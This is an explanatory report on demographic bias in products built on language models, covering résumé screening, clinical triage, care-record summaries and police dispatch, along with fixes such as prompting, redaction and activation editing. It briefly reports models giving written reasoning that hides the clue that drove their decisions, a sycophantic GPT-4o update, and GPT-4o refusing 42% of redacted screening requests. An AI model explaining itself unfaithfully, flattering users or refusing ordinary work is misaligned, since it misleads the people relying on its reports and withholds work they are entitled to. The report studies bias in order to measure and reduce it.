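Monitoring also requires the employer to know who belongs to which group. A foreign degree appears on the résumé, but a disability or an ethnic background often doesn't. Researchers call this problem fairness under unawareness. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) describes a partial solution for loans. A program changes a rejected applicant's profile until the lending system would approve it, and a classifier guesses the applicant's gender before and after the changes. If profiles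 first classified as female tend to be classified as male afterward, the lending system may be relying on traits associated with men. The method's reliability depends on the classifier's accuracy.

A customer might want to use its language model to guess applicants' ethnicity for the same purpose. But OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement with Cohere and AI21 Labs, lists classifying people by protected characteristics as an example of a use vendors should prohibit. The customer would need to check its vendor's terms first, even if it only wanted to look for discrimination.

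Even complete records don't show why a gap between groups of applicants exists, because the groups may differ in experience. Monitoring is therefore better for spotting a possible bias than for confirming it. The company can then use altered résumés to check.

### Asking the model to be fair

Once a customer has found a bias, the cheapest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt. Such instructions worked well in Anthropic's short decision scenarios in 2023. The evidence from Apple's experiments on prompting is much less encouraging. Sivakumar and colleagues tried several methods on sentences about occupations, with these results for Llama 3 8B:

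| Addition to the prompt | Average gender bias |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8% |
| An instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% |
| A request to explain possible stereotypes, then answer | 29.0% |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7% |
| A statement that most people in an occupation are of the less stereotypical gender | 9.3% |

*Prompts without worked examples; zero is ideal.*

The placeholder method worked less well elsewhere than its excellent results here suggest. The correlation between the model's original biases and its prompted ones fell to 0.69 in Llama 3 8B but stayed between 0.88 and 0.95 in the other three models, so the pattern of bias remained in those three even if the bias shrank. A stronger version of the last method, which made the reversed claim about all people in an occupation, turned the correlation negative in three models. The correlation reached −0.80 in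 Llama 3 70B, so the prompt had largely reversed that model's bias, but it stayed at 0.87 in Falcon. A customer can't choose one of these prompts from a published table and assume it will work.

Asking a model to explain its decisions doesn't reliably reduce bias. Across the 18 models that Tan and colleagues tested, requesting a short explanation slightly increased the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, from 0.065 to 0.072 in direct comparisons, although some models improved. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that no fairness prompt worked consistently, and that asking for reasons made models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. A hotel chain that asked for reasons could therefore shortlist far fewer candidates without reducing bias.

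### When the prompt describes a real company

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether fairness instructions still work when the prompt is more like one in a real product. They used real résumés and four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With these instructions in a simple prompt, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates stayed at about 2 percentage points or less in four open models. When they kept the instructions but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

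Adding the description of Meta also produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the description's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted that language.

Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés where the demographic clue changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them. A customer who read these explanations would find a plausible reason for each rejection.

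Most of these prompts still lacked a detailed job description, so they were simpler than a real screener's. Even so, the result is a strong reason to test a correction in the finished product and retest it after editing the prompt.

### Removing the clue

The customer can also delete the detail that causes the bias before the model reads it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared this with telling the model to ignore name and gender, using Japanese résumés and five models. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than identical candidates with male names. The instruction reduced the gap only to 0.14, a change that chance could explain, though the researchers tried just one wording. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap.

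Removing the names was almost certain to work, because it made the male and female prompts identical. Real résumés contain other clues. In the Singapore study, models could infer ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages a candidate spoke, and gender from activities and hobbies. Deleting those details would remove more of the bias, but a hotel might want to know that a receptionist speaks Mandarin.

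Redaction can also break the product. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced each name with a marker for a private person, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests.

To correct the penalty on foreign degrees, the software company could replace every university's name with the word "university". This would be easy and might work well, although a foreign address or employer could still suggest that a degree is foreign.

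### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing what happens inside the model. As a model reads a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for examples that signalled white candidates and for examples that signalled Black ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with race, $u$, and they found one for gender in the same way. During each decision, they applied this edit:

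$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the model's current list of numbers, $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along the direction $u$, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If examples of white candidates averaged 3 along this direction and examples of Black candidates averaged −1, the edit would set every résumé's value to 1. The model would then have much less information about race to use.

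The researchers tested the edit on Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B. It kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. They had found the directions using invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés. The only clue to race in those résumés was membership of a college's alumni group, so the edit did more than suppress a reaction to names.

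The edit somewhat reduced the models' general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point in Gemma 2 and Mistral, by 1.1 points in Gemma 3 27B and by 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. The method also needs examples of the groups concerned, and the study compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women. An edit for race might have no effect on a bias about foreign degrees.

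### An API or downloaded weights

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on models with downloadable weights. A vendor could apply it to a closed model, but a customer using an API could not.

| | Customer using an API | Customer running downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspect | Outputs, sometimes their probabilities, and the vendor's documents | Outputs and all internal activity, but often not the training data |
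| Can change | The prompt, the input and the use of the output; the weights only through any fine-tuning the vendor offers | The same, plus the weights and the internal activity |
| Can keep fixed | Its own prompt, and a pinned version until the vendor withdraws it | The model and the software around it, for as long as it keeps them |

Customers with access to the weights can also test for bias inside the model. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes such a test for credit decisions, in which researchers add a demographic signal to the model's internal activity and count how many decisions change. This could reveal a bias even when approval rates are equal across groups.

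Customers need hardware and skilled staff to use these advantages. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) notes that internal edits are newer and less widely used than other corrections. Most of the company teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models. A customer who switched to an open model to gain this control might have to accept a less capable model, and would need to test it for bias from the beginning.

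### How many customers test

There seems to be no reliable count of how many customers test their products for bias. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), based on interviews with 19 people who build products on existing models, reports that they have to judge qualities that are specific to the product and often hard to define. Three quarters of the teams in the study by Pan and colleagues had no formal set of test cases, so probably few of them ran thousands of matched pairs.

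Some companies can test for bias themselves. Observe.AI used real transcripts, and ManpowerGroup built a process that produces an audit report automatically, though it demonstrated the process on an example set of candidates. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that staff at the American health company CVS Health maintain. The toolkit generates responses to a customer's own prompts, calculates measures of bias and helps the customer choose which measures to use. Companies that publish their methods are probably more careful than average, so these examples are weak evidence of what a small software firm can do.

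In a survey reported by HR Dive, only 26% of employers using AI required human oversight of every rejection. But reviewing rejections one at a time is a poor way to find a small bias.

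## What happens when a product is built on a model with unknown biases?

A small bias in a model's scores can lead to a large gap in who gets a job interview, and the gap widens as the product selects a smaller share of applicants. Researchers have found biases in simulated hiring, medicine, care notes and police dispatch, but the size and even the direction of these biases vary from model to model. Very few researchers have traced a bias in a language model to a person it harmed.

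### From three points to a shortlist

Suppose the hotel chain's résumé screener takes three points off every applicant with a foreign degree, and applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The penalty is then 0.2 standard deviations. If the two groups are equally qualified and their scores follow a bell curve, the ratio of their selection rates is

$$\frac{1-\Phi(c+0.2)}{1-\Phi(c)}$$

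Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$, and $c$ is the cut-off, measured in standard deviations above the average score of applicants with domestic degrees.

| Domestic degrees selected | Foreign degrees selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 |

The ratio falls because a bell curve thins out quickly towards the top, so the same small shift removes a larger share of the people who score that high.

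Under the American four-fifths rule, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that the process disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. With the same bias, the screener passes if it selects half of the applicants with domestic degrees and fails if it selects a tenth of them. The deployer usually chooses the cut-off, so a vendor can't promise customers that its model satisfies the rule.

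The rule comes from US federal guidelines issued in 1978. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) treats it as a benchmark, not a legal verdict, and notes that EU and Spanish law have no equivalent number. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows American guidance and also requires the gap to be statistically significant before counting it as adverse impact.

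That second condition matters for the hotel chain. If half of its 400 applicants have foreign degrees and the recruiter reads the top 100 résumés, the penalty would typically produce a shortlist with 56 domestic degrees and 44 foreign ones. The ratio of foreign to domestic is 0.78, which is below four fifths, but a gap that large could easily arise by chance in a single job. On average, the penalty would still have kept about six people with foreign degrees off the shortlist.

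### Hiring tests that disagree about direction

The 2026 audit *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* shows how much the selection rate affects the ratio between groups' approval rates in real models. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants, so its gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names gives a ratio of about 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku approved only 25% and favoured women by 5.80 points. If 25% is the average of the rates for women and men, it approved about 28% of women and 22% of men, for a ratio of 0.79.

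Of the 13 models, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.92 points. Ten favoured women, and two showed no significant gap. The direction of the bias had therefore reversed for gender as well as race. Karvonen and Marks found the same preference for women when their prompts described a real company.

In a November 2026 study, however, Keita and colleagues found that all five models they tested estimated higher salaries for the male versions of résumés. One of those models, GPT-4o-mini, was 1.85 points more likely to invite women to a phone screen in the earlier audit. In the salary test, it estimated $899 a year more for the male version of a résumé than for the female version.

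These results are compatible. The audit changed only names, while the salary study changed several clues to gender at once. A model can also favour women in one task and men in another. An employer that used GPT-4o-mini for both tasks could interview slightly more women and then offer them less money than men. Someone who checked only the interview rates might conclude that the product favoured women.

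Results on race also differ between studies. In the audit, most models from 2024 onwards favoured Black names or showed no clear preference. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a 2025 experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. The audit reports race and gender separately, so a preference for Black women could hide a penalty for Black men in its averages. The difference could also come from the models and prompts, which were not the same in the two studies. Nobody has run both tests on the same models to find out which explanation is right.

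### Who gets a scan

The largest clinical study of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York and their colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and the same clinical details. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those described as low-income. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the models were more likely to send Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ patients to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. TechTarget reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often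 as clinically indicated. The bias could therefore harm patients through too much care as well as too little.

A later study by some of the same researchers found gaps in the opposite direction. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave twelve models 100 invented cases, each written once with no patient description and once with each of 33 descriptions. The models were 12.2 percentage points less likely to refer Black transgender women for mental health care than patients with no description, and 7.7 points less likely to refer homeless patients. The models recommended brain scans 4 points more often for low-income patients. The two studies covered different medical problems and tested different sets of models, so it is hard to say which difference caused the reversal.

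The gaps in the dizziness study shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. This suggests a hospital could reduce the bias by giving the model fuller, better-organised notes. That is harder in an emergency department, where patients often arrive without a diagnosis.

The previous two studies tested models directly, but *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a product that OpenAI had launched a month earlier and that millions of people had used. The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of invented patients and collected 960 responses by varying the patients' race, sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms.

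In one study, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from about 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. In one case of a dangerous complication of diabetes, the product underestimated the urgency in four of eight responses for Black patients and one of eight for white patients, though with so few responses this could easily be chance. Any difference was too small or too inconsistent for this test to detect, so the study doesn't show that the product treats the two groups equally.

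It did find a clear bias unrelated to the patient's group. In borderline cases, the recommendation changed 13.3% of the time with a reassuring remark from family or friends, compared with 3.3% without one. Most of the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable, but a patient whose relatives tend to dismiss symptoms could get different advice than a patient who lives alone.

### What care notes leave out

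Some organisations in Britain and the United States already use language models to summarise the long case records that social workers have to read. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, tested what happens to the details when a model summarises such records, using real records of 617 older people from a London local authority.

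Rickman had Llama 3 write a version of each record with the person's gender switched, and discarded pairs that no longer matched sentence by sentence. Two models from 2024, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, and two from 2019 then summarised both versions. The four models produced 29,616 summaries in six lengths.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. Gemma's summaries used more words about physical health for men than for women (15,065 and 14,391), and more about mental health (3,623 and 3,351). They used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

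The differences in total word counts are modest, about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health. But a care manager who reads only the summary may not know that a diagnosis is missing. Rickman also checked whether the models had invented diagnoses for men, and found only 18 invented terms in about 1.6 million checks across all four models. So the difference arose mainly because the models left things out of the women's summaries.

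In a system that allocates care by need, a cheerful description can make a person seem to need less help. Gemma's summaries of women were more positive, so someone who tested only tone could have wrongly concluded that the model favoured women.

Nobody received more or less care because of these summaries, so the effect on services is an inference. The records were also fairly short (200 to 500 words), and both models are now old. Comparing the models is still informative because they summarized the same records. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes from the comparison that choosing a model is itself a clinical decision. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, also found that biases differed between models doing the same task.

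### Eleven models answer the same emergency calls

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, measured how much the choice of model can matter. They wrote two versions of each of 15 emergency call transcripts and asked eleven models to choose one of five priority levels, from no officer needed to an immediate specialised response. For religion and race, only one version included a clue, such as a headscarf or the words "Black man". For gender, one version had a woman in a role and the other had a man.

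Each model classified both versions 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, for a total of 19,800 classifications. For each call, the measure of bias was

$$\Delta = \text{mean priority}_A - \text{mean priority}_B$$

where A is the version with the clue, or with the woman. A model's overall score is the average size of this difference, ignoring its sign. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.269, which is as large as if roughly one call in four moved by a full level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.221, GPT-5.2 scored 0.116 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.033. The most biased model therefore had 8.1 times the bias of the least biased.

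Nearly all the bias appeared in calls where the right response was unclear, such as someone loitering near a monument. The average difference was 0.207 levels in these nine scenarios, and 0.015 in the six that described violence in progress. A vendor that tested only calls about stabbings and hostage situations would have found almost no bias.

The same clue could raise the priority of one call and lower that of another. When a man left a bag at a subway station, nine of the eleven models gave the call a higher priority in English if there were signs that he was Muslim. When a man with a backpack stood near a monument, the same kind of clue lowered the priority Claude gave by 1.67 levels in English and 2 levels in Chinese. In a call about a man following someone home, seven models gave a lower priority in English if the caller said he was Black. The higher priority in the subway call could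 send armed officers to someone because of their religion, and the lower priority in the call about being followed could delay help for the caller.

The differences also varied by language. The average gender difference was 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Chinese, while the race difference was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Chinese. A dispatch centre that serves speakers of both languages would have to test in both.

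The ratio of 8.1 is sensitive to small changes in the lowest score, because that score is close to zero. If Llama had scored 0.05 instead of 0.033, the ratio would have been about 5. The 30 repetitions also differed only in how the caller opened and ended the call, so the evidence comes from just 15 scenarios. And because the study doesn't specify the correct priority for each call, a model that gave every call the same priority would score zero, the best possible result.

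A low bias score in one task is also weak evidence of low bias in another. Llama 3 treated men and women alike in the care notes, and Llama 4 Maverick did best in police dispatch, but Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap of the 14 models in the résumé audit.

Clear information doesn't always remove a bias. Elbouanani and colleagues used sentences that made the correct answer clear, yet the models favoured Western companies over others and penalised defence and pharmaceutical firms. They may have detected this bias partly because they measured the probabilities behind each answer, while Guey and colleagues recorded only the final choice. A name could make a model slightly less sure that a call is urgent without changing the priority it assigns. In a product that ranks suppliers by a risk score, the same small shift could change the order.

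### Compared with people

A biased product may still be fairer than the people it replaces. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. In these experiments, researchers send employers matched applications and count the replies.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* copied the design of one such experiment, in which large American companies favoured white names by 1.6 percentage points when researchers compared applications to the same employer. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger, but comparing percentage-point gaps can mislead when selection rates differ. In an older experiment in Boston and Chicago, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names, and called back those with white names about 50% more often. The callback rate for Black names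 was therefore about 0.67 times the rate for white names, a far worse ratio than GPT-3.5-turbo's 0.98. But GPT-3.5-turbo selected 91% of applicants, so its task was hardly the same as those employers', and neither the gaps nor the ratios settle whether the model or the employers were fairer.

Studies that compare people and AI on the same task are better evidence. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on recorded job interviews in which human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a study of 70,000 applicants in which those interviewed by an AI voice agent were more likely to receive an offer and to stay in the job. That result suggests the AI interviewed well, but a product can make better choices on average and still treat one group worse.

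*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses with two models on 1,505 children. The nurses chose the right level of urgency for 53.5% of girls and 52.7% of boys. ChatGPT 4o was right for 75.9% of girls and 76.3% of boys, and Grok 3 for 47.3% of girls and 46.8% of boys. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex for the nurses or either model. Replacing the nurses with ChatGPT 4o would have improved accuracy for both groups, while Grok 3 would have reduced it. But equal accuracy doesn't rule out bias, because a system could overestimate the urgency for boys as often as it underestimates it for girls.

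Human dispatchers also have the most trouble with unclear calls. Guey and colleagues cite an analysis of 515,155 calls to the police, in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of calls about events in progress but only 83% of other calls. The evidence suggests that human dispatchers treat calls about Black suspects as more urgent, which is the opposite of the models' error. A police force that replaced its dispatchers with a model could therefore end up with the opposite racial bias.

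### How few studies reach a real person

Most of this evidence comes from counterfactual tests on invented applicants, patients and callers. These tests are good at isolating a cause, but they can't show how many people the bias affects or whether a recruiter or doctor would have followed the recommendation. Studies of real decisions can show both, but they have more trouble isolating the cause.

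| Study | Language model? | Real people? | What it can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé, clinical and dispatch tests | Yes | No | From a changed detail to the model's output |
| Rickman | Yes | Real records, but no care decisions | From gender to the wording of a summary |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Yes, in a product in use | No | From a changed detail to the product's advice |
| Bommasani and colleagues | No | Yes | From an applicant to the software's recommendation |
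| Galdón-Clavell | No | Yes | From an applicant to the shortlist, but not to the software's part in it |

Bommasani and colleagues studied Pymetrics, whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. Across all applications, it recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. If the scores followed a bell curve, the two groups' averages would differ by about 0.15 standard deviations, and a stricter cutoff that only 10% of white applicants passed would lower the ratio to about 0.77.

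The researchers found adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 17.6%. Correcting for the number of tests reduces the share to 10.6%. About 60% of applicants had no race on record, so the true figure could be higher or lower. These disparities occurred even though Pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds and the games contain no explicit information about an applicant's race.

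Galdón-Clavell audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search for candidates on the TalentClue platform. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022. Men and women did about equally well overall, but in the middle salary band, women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the men's rate. Non-binary candidates did so at less than a third of the men's rate, though there were only 285 of them.

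The software may not have caused these disparities. At Barcelona Activa, employers set the requirements, analysts choose the search terms, the platform returns some of the candidates, and the analysts choose among them. The gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, and the employers, the analysts or the platform could have contributed to the change. A customer that found a similar gap in its own product couldn't conclude that the vendor's model had caused it.

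To trace a real harm to a language model, investigators would need the original input, the prompt and the model version. They would have to show that the output changes with an irrelevant detail, that a person or program acted on that output, and that the vendor's model has the same skew without the customer's instructions. None of the studies above does all of this. The lawsuit against the hiring software company Workday may eventually produce such evidence, but so far its claims are allegations.

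The closest documented case is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which reached real users and which OpenAI traced to its own training. The case was unusual because OpenAI also ran the product and could see both the model and the conversations. The lack of other documented cases is weak evidence that harm is rare, because the six people who lost a place on the hotel chain's shortlist have no way to find out what happened, and the chain has no reason to look for them.

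### What it costs the customer

When a bias is discovered, the company selling the product first has to decide whether to keep selling it. If the company behind the screener withdraws it, the hotel chain has to sort hundreds of résumés by hand. If the company leaves the screener running while it looks for a correction, it knowingly lets the penalty continue. The two companies may not have planned for this, since the model was otherwise working as expected.

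The company then has to find a way to correct the bias or switch to another vendor's model, check that the change doesn't harm another group, and test the whole product again.

Past decisions are harder to repair. Suppose the company discovers the penalty after the hotel chain has filled 100 jobs with 400 applicants each. If the penalty kept six applicants with foreign degrees off each shortlist, it affected about 600 people, and the jobs they applied for are now taken. To identify them, the company would need the prompt, any retrieved documents and every résumé, and would have to score the résumés again without the penalty. If the vendor has since shut down the model, the company would have to use a different one, which would rank the applicants differently for many other reasons.

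Software companies can make decisions easier to redo, as Pymetrics did. It stored the data from each applicant's games, and its models always gave the same score for the same data. Bommasani and colleagues could therefore calculate what would have happened if people had applied for other positions. A customer using a language model through an API can store the model's inputs and outputs, but not the model itself. Keeping years of résumés also creates a privacy risk.

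Barcelona Activa had far less information. It kept no record of the search terms its analysts used, the candidates the platform left out or the reasons for choosing one person over another. It didn't systematically find out who got the job either. TalentClue's owner didn't share the matching and ranking rules, or any fairness tests, with the agency or the auditor. The audit could show which groups did worse, but the agency couldn't work out which individuals should have been shortlisted.

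This uncertainty also damages trust. A hotel chain that learns of the penalty has reason to doubt every earlier ranking, including the many that were right. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe a similar problem with the messages ChatGPT Health shows to people at risk of suicide. The messages appeared unpredictably, sometimes less often when the danger seemed greater, so users couldn't learn when to rely on them.

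None of these studies estimates the cost of withdrawal, rework or lost trust, so a customer can't calculate how much testing is worth paying for. Some useful tests are cheap, though. Guey and colleagues published their scenarios and code so that a dispatch centre could test a model before buying it, and their audit needed only 1,800 one-word answers per model. A centre that ran it would learn a good deal about the model's biases on religion, gender and race in English and Chinese, but nothing about how the model treats a caller with a strong accent or a stammer.

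## What changes when many products use the same model?

When many products use one model, its biases can count against the same person repeatedly. An applicant rejected by one employer's software may also be rejected by the next employer's. Switching vendors only partly avoids this, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. The main advantage of sharing a model is that a vendor can correct it for many customers at once.

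### The claim about inherited defects

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, and large language models are the best-known kind. The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) is the usual source for the warning that a foundation model's defects "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream" (quoted in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*, 2025). The report concluded that developers of foundation models have a greater duty of care than developers of ordinary models.

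Products built on the same model don't always inherit its flaws. In the experiments on bias transfer, much depended on how the customer adapted the model. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuned models inherited security vulnerabilities from the original about half the time. The Stanford researchers themselves wrote that uniform failures were not inevitable and that the question needed more research.

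A related idea is algorithmic monoculture, the term Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin every field if all the farmers have planted the same crop.

### Five employers

Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of rejection at each of five employers. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all five reject the applicant is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. If all five use the same model in the same way, they all make the same decision, and the chance is 50%. The applicant passes 2.5 screenings on average in both cases, but with a shared model the applicant passes either all five or none.

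Now suppose that a penalty for foreign degrees raises the chance of rejection from 50% to 58%. If only one of five independent employers uses the biased model, the chance of rejection by all five rises from 3.1% to 3.6%. If all five use it, that chance rises from 50% to 58%.

Real employers fall between these extremes, and they may agree for good reasons. If half of the applicants are strong and have a 30% chance of rejection by each employer, while the other half are weak and have a 70% chance, 8.5% of applicants will be rejected by all five employers even if the employers decide independently. A rate above 3% therefore doesn't prove a shared bias.

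### When a more accurate ranking leads to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan argued that sharing an algorithm can hurt employers too, even if it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither can see it. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

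For example, suppose three candidates are worth 20, 10 and 0. Each firm's recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, one of the standard ranking formulas that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a firm's hire has the following average value:

| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
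| Firm uses its recruiters | 12.41 | 12.29 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 12.77 | 12.36 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 12.36 each, although each would have got 12.41 if both had kept their recruiters. The firm that hires first gains from the better ranking. The second firm loses more than the first gains, because it has to take the next name on the same list, when an independent ranking might have corrected some of the list's mistakes.

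The loss in this example is less than half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example in which it is about 4%. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, and sharing has no effect under another standard ranking formula. They prove that sharing can do harm but don't estimate how much it does in practice.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) has since put a limit on the loss. When firms act in their own interest, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what it would be with the best choice of rankings, however many firms and rankings there are. This limit is loose, and it assumes that each ranking is more likely than not to put the better of any two candidates first. A screener that penalises foreign degrees can violate this assumption when two applicants are closely matched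 and the better one has the foreign degree. The guarantee weakens as such biases grow, and the loss can be arbitrarily large if there is no limit on the biases.

### How often systems fail the same people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the harm to individuals outcome homogenisation. They measure it with a ratio:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{share expected if the systems failed independently}}$$

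A value of 1 means the failures overlap no more than chance would predict. In the five-employer example, sharing one model gives a value of 16.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for this overlap in commercial services that recognised spoken commands, emotions in faces or the tone of a text, comparing three vendors on each task. On one speech dataset, the three services failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. All three failed on 12.9% of recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their failures had been independent. The failures overlapped more than chance would predict in all eleven datasets. Some of the recordings, faces and texts may have been harder for any system, though the researchers had no trouble labelling the faces they gave as examples.

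The researchers also tracked which errors a vendor corrected when it improved its service. On average, only 10% of the corrected errors were cases that both other vendors also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors the vendor could have corrected. In one dataset, Amazon corrected 303 errors, none of them in cases that both competitors had also got wrong. Most of the improvement therefore went to people for whom at least one other service already worked.

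In a 2022 study, Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing causes the overlap by training simple models to predict outcomes such as employment and health insurance. Models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source. The two sets of models were about equally accurate, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

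Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. On images, models built on the same foundation model overlapped less than models trained from scratch. On text, the overlap was greatest when the researchers trained only a final layer on top of an unchanged foundation model. Prompting also leaves the model unchanged, so prompted products may overlap more than fine-tuned ones, but the study didn't test this.

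The best evidence from real applicants comes from a 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues of Pymetrics, although the Pymetrics software scores applicants on games and isn't a language model. The software rejected 10% of the people who applied for four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten from all ten. If the decisions had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% and 0.02% would have been rejected from every position.

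The researchers compared this with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found that repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict. But the economists had made the applications about equally appealing, so differences in quality could add few repeated rejections. Pymetrics also reused each applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor set of results could count against a person at several employers.

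When the researchers had one vendor, Pymetrics, score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. But in a more realistic simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### Does it help to switch vendors?

A hotel chain that distrusts its résumé screener and switches to one built on another vendor's model may still get many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Two models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes,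 even when they came from different companies, so customers who all choose the most accurate models may end up with much the same errors.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and treated the difference between a model's rating and a human's as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for two models from the same company, a difference that could be due to chance. The 0.65 is probably too high, because a mistake in the human rating would count as an error by every model.

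The researchers then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% received none, though some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. If every firm had used one model in the same way, 75% would have received none. Many more applicants therefore get an interview when firms use different models, but it made fairly little difference whether those models came from one company or several.

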